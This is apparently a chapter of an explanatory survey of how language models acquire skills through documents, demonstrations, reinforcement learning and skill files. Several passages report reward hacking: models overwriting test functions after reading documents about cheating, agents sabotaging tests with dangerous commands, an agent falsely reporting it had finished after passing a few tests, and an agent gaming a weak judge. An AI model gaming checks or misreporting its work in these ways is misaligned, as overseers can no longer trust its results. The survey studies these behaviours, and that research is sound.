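The experiments so far used narrow behaviours with clear rules. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, tested a broader tendency. Reward hacking is getting a high score on a task without achieving its purpose, such as by altering the tests that check a program. The researchers had a model write two large sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude always hacks its rewards when it can in one set and never does in the other. Neither set contains an example of reward hacking.

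The researchers trained several models on documents that describe Claude either as a cheat or as honest, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat. For the largest model in the main series, the rate of reward hacking was 4.7% before this training, 9.1% after training on the documents about cheating, and 3.5% after training on those about honesty. A version of Claude Haiku changed in a similar way. The results for smaller models were less consistent, and many of the tasks had vague criteria, such as whether a product review exaggerated a phone's features.

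Rates were much lower on a task with a clearer criterion. Models solved Python exercises and could see that they were able to overwrite the function that tested their answers. After training on the documents about cheating, and then simple training on how to format answers, Haiku tried this in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. A model that hadn't read the documents tried it in 0.02%.

The largest model's private notes changed more than its behaviour. Notes about maximising reward rose from 0.5% of cases to 7.3% after training on the documents about cheating, and to 2.2% after training on the documents about honesty, some of which present honesty as the best way to earn reward. The honesty documents made the model reason about reward more often but cheat less often, so judging it only by the topics in its notes would have given the wrong direction for the change in its behaviour.

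More realistic later training removed most of these effects, including the attempts to overwrite tests. The two sets of text were also very large, at 92 million and 150 million tokens, and were all concentrated at the end of pretraining. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary. The study suggests that what a model reads about itself can influence its behavior, but gives little reason to think that a few documents in an ordinary training set would have a visible effect.

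### Turning a skill file into demonstrations

If models learn more readily from demonstrations, a developer who has only a description could use it to generate them. Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Skill-to-LoRA*, did this with skill files for programming agents. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter, while leaving the original parameters unchanged. For each skill file, a language model wrote requests for which the file would be useful, then responded to each with the file in its context. Zhang and Qi trained an adapter for Qwen3.6-27B to produce those responses without the file. The adapter had about 0.02% as many parameters as the model.

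They tested the adapters on 210 programming tasks, ten for each of 21 skills. The table shows the number of tasks solved.

| Skill | No skill file | File in the prompt | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Writing changelogs | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Calculating financial risk | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Monitoring Python programs | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| All 21 skills | 59 | 54 | 65 |

The adapters did best overall, but a lead of six tasks over the model without any skill file could easily be chance. The effects also varied by skill. Both the file and the adapter helped a lot with changelogs, but both apparently made the agent worse at monitoring Python programs, which suggests that learning a procedure well doesn't help if the procedure doesn't suit the task.

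Zhang and Qi also loaded the wrong adapters on purpose. The agent solved 46.7% of tasks with the right adapter, 35.6% with the adapter for the least similar skill, and 35.6% with the right file in the prompt. The wrong adapter was therefore as useful as the correct instructions, so part of the benefit probably came from general habits such as inspecting files and checking the result. The 11-point gap between the right and wrong adapters suggests that the adapters had also learned something about their particular skills.

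The training responses, which Zhang and Qi call demonstrations, are closer to worked plans. The instructions for writing them specified steps and short code snippets in under 700 words, covering which files to inspect and how to verify the result. The procedure didn't include running the code or checking whether the plans worked, so an adapter could learn to recommend a test without training on what to do when the test fails.

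## Training a model by practice

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own scored attempts, so it has to deal with the results of its own commands, which it never does when it trains only on other people's plans and logs. Such practice has greatly improved agents that work in terminals, browsers and software projects, although the model has to succeed at least occasionally before it can learn anything.

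Researchers disagree about whether practice gives a model new abilities or makes its existing abilities more reliable. They also disagree about how much it matters that a model normally stops learning when its developer releases it.

### One update, step by step

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes how a model can practise on SWE-bench's bug reports. The model works inside a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer with no internet connection, until it submits its solution. It then receives a reward of 1 if the project's tests pass and 0 if they don't.

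Suppose the task is the date-parsing job described earlier, and the model gets eight attempts at it.

1. The training software starts eight identical containers, each with a copy of the faulty invoicing program.
2. The model works on the bug separately in each one, and its attempts differ.
3. Two attempts make use of the country code and pass every test. Six stop after switching the date format, which breaks the American invoices, so they fail.
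4. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The passing attempts are therefore 0.75 above average and the failing ones 0.25 below. Researchers call these differences advantages.
5. Training changes the parameters to make what the model wrote in the two passing attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and what it wrote in the six failing attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each.

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) writes the contribution of one attempt as A(q, r) · ∇_θ log π_θ(r | q), where q is the task, r is the attempt and A is its advantage. The gradient, ∇_θ log π_θ(r | q), is the direction of change in the parameters θ that raises the attempt's log-probability fastest. A popular method called GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, which is 0.43 here, giving weights of about 1.73 and −0.58. If only one attempt had passed,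 its weight would have been 2.65, so rare successes count for more.

The model trains in situations it reached by itself, as Ross and Bagnell recommended, but nobody shows it a correct solution. It gets one number for the whole attempt instead of an expert's correction at each step. Every token in a passing attempt has the same advantage, so training can make a wrong first guess more likely along with the recovery from it. Training needs many attempts to separate useful steps from useless ones.

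If all eight attempts fail, the average reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the parameters don't change. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will fail all eight about 92% of the time (0.99^8), and one that succeeds once in 10,000 tries will almost never have a success to learn from. That is why developers usually train a model on demonstrations first.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how much preparation before practice can matter. Models had to work out the result of four text operations in a row, such as shifting letters and changing their case. A model that practised without preparation stayed below 3% accuracy, even after 80 million tokens. A model that first trained on combined operations began practice at about 40% and reached about 50% within 40 million tokens, including the preparation.

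A group in which all eight attempts pass has no effect either, and such groups become common as a model improves. When Xu and colleagues trained a small model on 12,000 maths problems, the share it solved on every attempt rose from almost nothing to over half within 50 updates and later settled around 75%, leaving only about 3,000 problems useful for training.

### Building somewhere to practise

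Agents need thousands of tasks to practise on, each with a working computer and a reliable check. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how AI agents can build such tasks from past changes to software projects. They package the project as it was before a change, a description of what the change should achieve, a reference solution and a set of tests. The developers then run the tests before and after applying the solution. Some tests must fail before and pass after, which confirms that there is something to fix and that the solution fixes it. Tests of other features must keep passing.

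The model may still find a way to pass the tests without doing the work. *What Broke & Why* warns that an agent with unrestricted access to a terminal will try dangerous commands, and recommends a filter, partly to stop the agent from passing by sabotaging the tests.

Developers can also have AI invent the tasks. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) did this in four stages: generating descriptions, building and checking containers, writing tests, and removing tasks that seemed unsolvable. This left 3,255 tasks in areas such as file handling and databases. After practising on them, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 53.3% of similar tasks it hadn't trained on, up from 10.7%.

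Practising on-screen work is expensive because each attempt ties up a live web page or a virtual machine. *MintAct* (2026) therefore used programming agents to write imitation phone and desktop software as web pages. Its agent practised on about 16,300 tasks in 3,348 of these environments, and a language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

Many generated tasks are faulty. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, examined a public collection of about 15,000 terminal tasks and found at least one problem in over 60% of them, such as weak tests or tests that didn't match the instructions. They removed these tasks, then dropped any that GPT-5.4 failed twice. Models that practised on the remaining 3,500 tasks improved more than models that practised on the whole collection. Averaged over four model sizes, their gains were about twice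 as large on one benchmark and 30% larger on another.

In an earlier trial on another unfiltered collection, Yao and colleagues gave the model partial credit for passing some of a task's tests. Its scores rose on the practice tasks but fell on outside benchmarks. It seems to have learned to pass a few tests and then report that it had finished. A model first trained on a wider range of demonstrations didn't get worse in this way, perhaps because it could do the tasks without the shortcut.

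Rewarding good habits directly can also fail. Agents that check their work before finishing succeed more often, so Yao and colleagues gave a model a bonus for checking. It checked more often, but its scores didn't improve. A penalty for repeating nearly identical commands did help.

### Scores before and after practice

Yao and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters in two stages, first on 78,000 logs of terminal work and then by practice on the filtered tasks. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a browser agent half that size in the same order, with practice on live websites. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports a similar comparison on 270 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified that the model hadn't trained on. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one try. The first row is an average over four benchmarks, and the second is an average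 over three.

| Kind of work | Original model | After demonstrations | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | 5.7 | 12.5 | 19.4 |
| Live websites | 39.3 | 52.0 | 68.4 |
| Real bug reports | 31.9 | 35.2 | 43.0 |

The browser agent's demonstrations were logs of 412 successful attempts by a model with almost 60 times as many parameters. That larger model averaged 62.3% on the same three benchmarks, so after practice the small agent did better than the model it had copied. Its average attempt also got shorter, from 14.0 steps to 8.9, and it wrote about what was blocking it in 23.7% of steps, up from 14.2%.

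The demonstrations were still important. On one benchmark's hard tasks, practice added 22.3 percentage points for the model that had seen demonstrations and 2.3 points for the model that hadn't. But more demonstrations weren't always better. When Yang and colleagues started an agent with 1,900 less carefully chosen demonstrations, it soon stopped improving and finished behind the agent that had started with 412.

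Practice on bug reports also improved the model's performance on other projects. On 90 reports from projects not used in training, its success rate rose from 32.2% after demonstrations to 40.0% after practice. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, most of the gain came from demonstrations, which raised the score from 2.3% to 15.7%. Practice then raised it to 20.2%. These studies show that practice can add a lot to what a model has gained from demonstrations, but they don't show which method is more effective, because none of them gave a model equal amounts of both.

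### Does practice create skill or make it dependable?

A model whose score rises from 52% to 68% with practice may have learned to do something new, or it may already have been able to solve the extra tasks on some tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each of a set of maths, programming and visual problems, before and after practice, and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

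The practised models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more. On one set of maths problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its practised version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, practice raised the success rate on single attempts at the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

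Practice can raise a model's average success rate on a single try while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many tries. Suppose a model solves problem A on 30% of tries and problem B on 2%, and practice raises A to 90% but lowers B to 0%. The average success rate on one try rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 tries at each problem, though, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the practised model would solve only A.

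Some correct answers in maths are lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them. Of 25 very hard school maths problems that an original model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The programming results followed the same pattern, and programs rarely pass a full set of tests by luck. The researchers also found that the original model was quite likely to give the practised model's answers, although they checked this on only two problems. Unlike practice, training on a stronger model's solutions raised the success rate even when the model was given many attempts.

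Even if Yue and colleagues are right, practice produces skill as defined here, the ability to succeed reliably. A programmer has little use for an agent that fixes a bug once in 256 tries. The results of Yue and colleagues cast doubt on the narrower claim that practice leads a model to solutions it could not have found before. They tested single answers, not long jobs in which the model sees the results of its actions, and they suggest that practice on such jobs might produce something new. The browser agent of Yang and colleagues stayed ahead of the original model when both had up to four attempts, but four is far too few to settle the question.

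Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reply that training on problems a model can already solve gives it little incentive to learn anything new. They invented 25 operations on strings of letters, with meaningless names such as func_16. One operation removes repeated neighbouring letters and another removes vowels, so applying the first and then the second to "tiheass" gives "ths". They first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters until it could apply each operation by name. The model then practised on problems that combined two operations, earning a reward only for right answers. The test problems used operations that it had never practised combining.

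Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three operations, which weren't part of the practice, and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. Practice on single operations left both close to zero. When the model was instead fine-tuned on its own correct solutions to the two-operation problems, its accuracy on three operations never exceeded 2.6%. The benefit of practice therefore didn't come simply from seeing the problems or repeating correct answers.

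On problems with five operations, the practised model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Before practice, the model's errors usually came from ignoring an operation or misreading how the operations fitted together. After practice, it never ignored an operation, and most of its errors came from getting a single one wrong.

The ability also carried over to a number puzzle that the model hadn't practised. Accuracy on puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35% when the model had already learned the basic arithmetic moves, but a version that hadn't learned them failed completely.

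Yuan and colleagues compare this with Anderson's account of how people build new skills out of existing ones. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found an even closer parallel in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Their models learned to merge several small steps of a symbol puzzle into one valid larger step, much as people merge rules in Anderson's account. In a test on simplifying logic circuits, a practised model found solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before practice.

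However, practice doesn't always teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that could solve separate arithmetic problems practised on chains of three to five. They improved a lot if their earlier training had included chains of two, but otherwise didn't improve at all.

### Why the answer depends on the starting model

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether practice creates abilities depends on two things about the model before practice: whether it ever produces a complete solution, and whether it can carry out each part when told to.

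- If it can do both, practice makes success more frequent, as Yue and colleagues found.
- If it knows the parts but hardly ever combines them correctly, practice may teach the combination, provided that some attempt succeeds.
- If a part is missing, the model needs other training first.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit numbers. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Starting from 52814, F gives 28145 and then G gives 58145. The problems chained two to four operations. Qu prepared several versions of three small models in different ways, then gave each version the same 150 updates of practice. The table shows the percentage of new problems that one of these models, Qwen3-1.7B, solved.

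| Preparation | Before, 1 try | Before, 64 tries | After, 1 try | After, 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F and G separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 | 18.0 | 45.2 | 48.2 |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 | 89.3 | 98.8 | 100 |

The model in the second row could do each operation perfectly but gained nothing from practice, because it never solved a whole problem and so never earned a reward. With 100 combined examples, practice raised its success rate both with one try and with 64. With 300, it could already solve most problems before practice, which mostly made it more consistent.

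The one apparent exception was Gemma-3-1B, which also knew both operations and solved none of the test problems beforehand, yet reached 47.6% after practice. Qu found in the training logs that it had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 tries, and these few lucky successes were evidently enough for it to learn from.

The evidence for the other half of Qu's theory is weaker. Models that had learned F separately, but had seen G only in 300 combined examples, failed almost every test of G alone. According to the theory, they lacked a necessary part, but practice still raised their success rate on a single try from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. They could apparently use G inside a chain but not on its own. Qu accepts that testing the parts hasn't yet been shown to predict anything that counting complete solutions doesn't. The experiments also used tiny models and toy problems,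 and nobody can list the parts of a real programming job so neatly.

Still, Qu's account may explain why Yuan and colleagues got a different result from *Select and Improve*. The Llama model already solved about 5% of problems with three operations before it practised combining them, so practice could produce successes to reinforce. If the models in *Select and Improve* never completed a chain, there were no successes to reinforce.

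Xu and colleagues combined two maths problems into one by making the second depend on the first. For example, if the first answer is 7 and the second problem contains a 1, they call the first answer X, define Y as 6 less than X, and replace the 1 with Y. This made problems that had become too easy useful for practice again. Compared with practice on the original problems, the method raised average scores on six benchmarks by 3.3 to 10.5 points, depending on the model. The dependence between the problems was important, because placing two unconnected problems side by side made the results worse. The scores are averages over single attempts, so the original models might have found the solutions with more tries.

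A more useful result for training agents may be that practising single steps does little to prepare a model for a long series of them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had models practise either single edits to stored data, such as inserting an item into a list, or long series of edits. Models that practised single edits got better at those but gained little on the series, while models that practised the series improved at both. In a series, as in an agent's work, a model has to continue from its own earlier results.

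Yao and colleagues looked for the same distinction in real terminal work. They had GPT-5.4 label which of 60 skills, such as running a test program or installing a package, an agent used in each of 589 tasks. Skills that were rare before practice stayed rare, and skills that were used together before practice were still used together afterward (a correlation of 0.83). But the skills the agent used for a given task changed (a correlation of 0.27). Habits such as checking results and avoiding repetition predicted success fairly well, while the skills an agent had used predicted it little better than chance.

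This suggests that agents mostly learn from practice when to use what they already know, which is what Ryle's poor chess player lacked. But the list of 60 skills was fixed in advance, so the study would have missed any skill that wasn't on it. Taken together, the experiments persuade me that practice can produce new combinations as well as more dependable ones. I see much less evidence that it can supply a missing basic ability. (A later section describes a study in which practice also narrowed the gap between the move a model recommends and the one it makes.)

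### Learning after release

Employees keep practising at work. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in an essay that language models' fundamental problem is that they can't do this. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated them 5 out of 10. His complaint was that they never got better at his particular job, not that they were stupid. His human editors kept noticing small things and improving.

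Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching a child the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into it, listening to the sound and adjusting. In his hypothetical, a student gets only one attempt. At her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong for the next student, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. That student fails too, so the teacher improves the instructions for a third. Patel says that no child would ever learn this way, however good the instructions became, and that users have no other way to teach a language model.

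Developers can train models by reinforcement learning, but Patel says this isn't the deliberate, adaptive process that people go through. His editors learned their work without anyone building a special practice environment for each part of it. He grants that models learn within a session. After he rewrites a paragraph, the model's next suggestion is often good, but it loses that understanding when the session ends. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

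In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems have less and less left to gain from human data, and that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. They want agents to learn from a stream of experience over months or years. They also want rewards to depend on measured results, such as a student's exam marks, instead of an expert's opinion of an untried plan.

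Silver and Sutton want much the same thing as Patel, but they think existing methods are already a strong enough foundation. Their argument is most convincing where results are quick and easy to check, as with proofs and programs. It is harder to measure whether an agent has chosen the right clip from an interview.

One reply to Patel is that models can keep notes. He thinks a text summary loses too much, and reports that Claude Code would undo an improvement they had made together because the summary left out the reason for it. But he makes a partial exception for software, since so much of that work is already text. The comparison also treats the model as a beginner. A trained saxophonist who joins a new band can learn a lot from a page of notes about how the band plays, and a model that has practised on thousands of programming tasks is more like her than like the child. Experiments can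 test how much notes help, and the next section covers some that use skill files agents write for themselves.

A second reply is to retrain the model regularly. In a comment below the essay, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, expects developers to add a round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day, using more and more data from real jobs. The co-author gave a 50% chance that flexible learning would be in use by the end of 2028. New versions now come out quickly. Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. But all customers get the same version, so retraining helps Patel only if many other customers share his preferences.

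Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that reinforcement learning could work much like human learning. People notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and a model could do the same using feedback from users and its own judgement of the results. He thinks current models are worse at this because they learn less from each attempt and judge their own work less reliably, though he considers both differences of degree. He guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would already solve Patel's podcast problems if someone offered it as an easy-to-use product.

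Greenblatt also doubts that slow learning on the job is usually what limits agents. He thinks developers can make up for it with huge amounts of practice before release, because every copy of the model then benefits. Some later results support this. *MintAct*'s imitation software is a version of an idea Patel had doubted would work soon, in which models build interfaces to practise on. Yao and colleagues found that practice on debugging and system administration alone also improved an agent's work with data and numbers. But the best agents of late 2026 still completed fewer than half of OS-Omni's iPhone tasks, so broad practice doesn't yet make up for everything a model hasn't practised.

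Yang and colleagues' browser agent, an example of how far learning in a live setting had come by 2026, trained on real websites, where pages change and connections fail. But the developers chose its tasks in advance, and its parameters stopped changing when training ended. It made about 54,000 attempts at 2,200 tasks, or roughly 25 per task. An editor who needed that many tries, along with practice on thousands of other tasks, would soon lose the job Patel describes. None of the training studies described here tested the kind of learning he asks for, steady improvement over months of ordinary work for one employer.

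The same project supports Greenblatt's point about judgement. When Yang and colleagues used a small model that hadn't been trained to judge, the agent's rewards went up but its real success rate went down, because it had learned to do what the judge rewarded rather than complete the tasks. A judge of the same size that they had trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts worked almost as well as GPT-4.1. An agent that kept learning from its own verdicts at work could go wrong in the same way, and its employer might not notice without an independent check.

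## Giving a trained model a manual

Yang and colleagues' browser agent improved over about 54,000 attempts as its developers adjusted its parameters. When an agent needs to follow a company's procedures right away, it is usually simpler to write them down and put the text in the agent's input. To measure how much this helps, researchers give the same model the same tasks with and without the text. Worked examples and specific procedures have raised scores a great deal in these experiments. General explanations have helped much less, as have instructions that a model wrote for itself without new information.

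### Translating from a grammar book

In an early test of this kind, Tanzer and colleagues (2024) gave models a grammar book for Kalamang and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. Kalamang is a recently documented language of western New Guinea, and the models had not been trained on it. The book's roughly 500 pages explain the grammar and include more than a thousand translated example sentences. The results suggested that a model could learn to translate a language by reading a description of it.

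In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) checked which part of the book was responsible. They separated the examples from the explanations by hand and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table shows chrF++ scores, which measure how closely the characters and words of a translation match a reference translation (higher is better).

| Text in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
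|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Plain example sentences | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word labels | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The book's examples and word pairs | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The whole book scored 0.7 points higher than the best examples-only prompt for translating into Kalamang, and 0.3 points lower than the best one for translating into English. For translation into Kalamang, the book's explanations alone scored about 8 points lower than its examples and word pairs. The explanations helped a model that had nothing else but added almost nothing once it had the examples. Length didn't help either, since a prompt with about 800 tokens of examples scored 38.9 into Kalamang, higher than the whole book at nearly 100,000 tokens.

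The word-by-word labels complicate this result because they are descriptions too. Under each word, linguists write its meaning and grammatical role, for instance that "fish" is the object. Adding these labels to the plain sentences raised the score for translating into Kalamang by 7 points, though it didn't help with translating from Kalamang. Lampinen and colleagues' learners also benefited from explanations attached to particular examples. A rule may be easier to use when the text also shows a case it applies to.

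Descriptions also did better on a task that tested grammar directly. When the model had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one, a list of the language's grammatical features improved its accuracy by up to 8 points compared with the whole book. The book was hard to learn from because its author wrote it for linguists, not for people learning to speak Kalamang. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also an old model, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current models.

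### Knowledge found only in the prompt

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of texts with CL-bench. Experts wrote or adapted 500 texts, including the laws of a fictional country, the rules of invented games and the manuals of imaginary products. Each text comes with up to 12 tasks, for a total of 1,899. A model answers in writing and passes a task only if its answer meets all of the task's yes/no criteria, which average 16.6 per task. GPT-5.1 grades the answers, and people who checked 100 of its decisions agreed with over 90% of them.

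Without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so the necessary information almost certainly came from the prompt. With the texts, the ten models tested at launch solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. They did worst, solving about 12%, on tasks that required them to find a pattern in data or reason about a simulated environment instead of applying a stated rule.

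One task gives the model the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones. A user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks with the command `force_launch_override()`. Gemini 3 Pro met two of the four criteria. It correctly refused, since the documentation contains no such command. But the procedure it wrote instead left out the required request for airspace clearance, even though its explanation mentioned the related error code. It also didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination.

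*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this pattern is common. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. If it had the same 76% chance of meeting each criterion, it would solve a task with 17 criteria only about 1% of the time, so its errors are concentrated in certain tasks. It missed exactly one criterion on 281 tasks, and in three-quarters of these it had broken a local rule, such as one about format, order or a required label.

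These rules are usually missing from the user's request but almost always appear in the supplied text. When Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to list what an acceptable answer must do, its lists covered 94.4% of the criteria that concerned local rules. Its score rose to 28.1% when they had it write such a list before answering, check its draft against the list and fix any violations. Lists meant for other tasks lowered the score below the starting point, so the benefit came from the list's content and not merely from the extra work.

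More than 70% of the tasks therefore remained unsolved even with a nearly complete list of the rules. This resembles Ryle's example of a chess player who could recite every maxim and still play badly. However, all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the failures, because an answer that breaks one formatting rule may still be useful.

Epoch AI's *CL-bench* describes the test as a measure of whether a model can absorb new knowledge and reason with it, but that is true of only part of the test. By Zhong and colleagues' count, over half of the criteria test whether the model follows local rules, and fewer than a quarter clearly test factual content. A low score can therefore reflect carelessness as much as failure to learn.

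The 28.1% figure, from July 2026, is for a model released in 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. But on *CL-bench Life* (2026), a related test that uses everyday material, the newer GPT-5.4 solved only 19.3% of the tasks when given the material and 1.7% without it. One task is to find the largest recurring waste of money in four months of bank statements.

### Skill files written by experts

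Companies often write skill files for the agents they deploy, and SkillsBench tests whether such files help. It has 87 tasks in eight fields. People who know the work wrote or chose the files for each task, and programs check the results. In its developers' latest trials, 18 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with the files and three times without.

The files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, so about a quarter of the attempts that would have failed without them succeeded. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026) reports separate trials with newer models from November. The ten largest gains it lists range from 17.6 to 25.4 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest score with files, 69.8%, at 9 cents per task. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6% at $4.52 per task.

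Some individual gains were very large. In one task, the agent has to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without a file, agents tried simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution and succeeded 1.9% of the time. Success rose to 68.5% with a file that named the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for floods, the log-Pearson Type III, and gave the exact Python calls for fitting it. In another task, on hedge funds' official filings, success rose from zero to 68.5% as well when agents had a file explaining where the filings are and how to compare them.

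In an earlier version of the benchmark, with 84 tasks, success rose from 34.2% to 86.1% in healthcare, but only from 34.4% to 38.9% in software engineering. A likely reason is that models have already trained on far more text about software than about, say, combining hospital records from different sources. This fits Zhang and Qi's finding that 21 skill files for programming did a model slightly more harm than good.

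The average gain shows how much a good file can help on a task that needs one, so it probably overstates what a file downloaded from the internet would do. SkillsBench included only tasks that were much easier with a file than without one, and it used high-quality files. On its own 12-point quality scale, its files averaged 10.1, while publicly available ones averaged 6.2.

Long files helped less. In the current version, the developers sorted the tasks by the total length of their files.

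| Length of the files | Tasks | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 22 | 19.0 |
| Next quarter | 22 | 21.5 |
| Longer | 38 | 14.5 |
| Longest 5% | 5 | 0.7 |

Similarly, tasks with two or three files gained 19.0 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. The developers suspect that long instructions distract the agent or contradict each other. But this compares different tasks, and the group with the longest files has only five tasks. A complicated task may need a long file and still be hard with it. A proper test would vary the length of the files for the same set of tasks.

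Files also made agents worse at a few tasks. A file on scheduling exams, for example, lowered the success rate by 7.4 points. Some of these files led the agent to use an elaborate method where a simpler one would have worked. Others replaced the agent's own good approach with a general procedure, or led the agent to use a tool it couldn't debug.

### Files that models write for themselves

If reading a procedure helps, an agent might be able to write its own and then follow it. SkillsBench tested this with three agents. Each agent read the task, inspected the working environment and wrote skill files without solving the task. It then attempted the task in a new session, with those files provided. The table gives success rates in percent.

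| Agent | No file | Self-written files | Expert files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Expert files raised scores by 18 to 25 points, and self-written ones lowered them by 8 to 12. The earlier version of SkillsBench reported an average loss of only 1.3 points from self-written files. In that version, the agent wrote down its procedure and attempted the task in the same session, so whatever it noticed while writing was still in its context. The new version uses two sessions, so the agent loses anything it didn't write in the file. The tasks and models also changed between the versions, so the new procedure may not account for the whole difference.

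The developers looked through some of the runs to find out what went wrong. In one, while writing its file, the agent assumed that a 3D scan was measured in millimetres and built the conversion into a script. In later sessions it ran the script without checking the units and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The expert file warned against this assumption, although the developers later changed the check to also accept the millimetre reading. In another run, the agent spent so long writing the file that it never got to the task. The clearest success was a kind of leak, because the file listed the components that needed fixing.

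In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the developers examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the files. But ignoring the files can't explain why an agent does worse with them than without them, so part of the loss remains unexplained. A few runs were missing, and the faulty check on the 3D scan also lowered the score. The evidence that these files don't help is much stronger than the evidence that they lower scores by 8 to 12 points.

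Self-written files do help when the model has something new to put in them. In *From Context to Skills* (2026), models turned CL-bench's texts into skill files and then used those files on the tasks. GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.1% to 25.8%, and GPT-4.1's from 11.1% to 16.5%. The files only restated information from the texts, in a form closer to a set of instructions.

A manual can also come from an agent's own earlier attempts. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, collected logs of agents' successes and failures at terminal tasks and had a model turn them into skill files. To compare these files with several other texts, they had an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro attempt 26 tasks five times each.

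| Text supplied | Attempts that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0 |
| Short plan, from the task's instructions | 47.7 |
| Template for testing the work, from the logs | 59.2 |
| Cleaned-up logs | 62.3 |
| Skill file, from the logs | 79.2 |

A plan based only on the instructions didn't help, just as self-written files in SkillsBench didn't. The file based on experience helped a lot, but it had to be the right experience. With GPT-5.3-Codex on a similar set, a file drawn from five successful runs raised the success rate from 59% to 75%, and one drawn from five failed runs lowered it to 52%. The Gemini agent, using a file drawn from three successes and two failures, succeeded 75% of the time if the file's writer had the runs' outcomes and 40% if it didn't.

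These results partly answer Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that a model can't build up experience at work. An agent that practises a job, finds out which attempts worked and writes down what it learned can do the job better next time, with no change to its parameters. However, the agents repeated the same tasks they had practised, whereas Patel's editors get better at transcripts they have never seen. The writer was told to leave out task-specific data, but a file could still contain most of a solution.

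### How a file changes what the agent does

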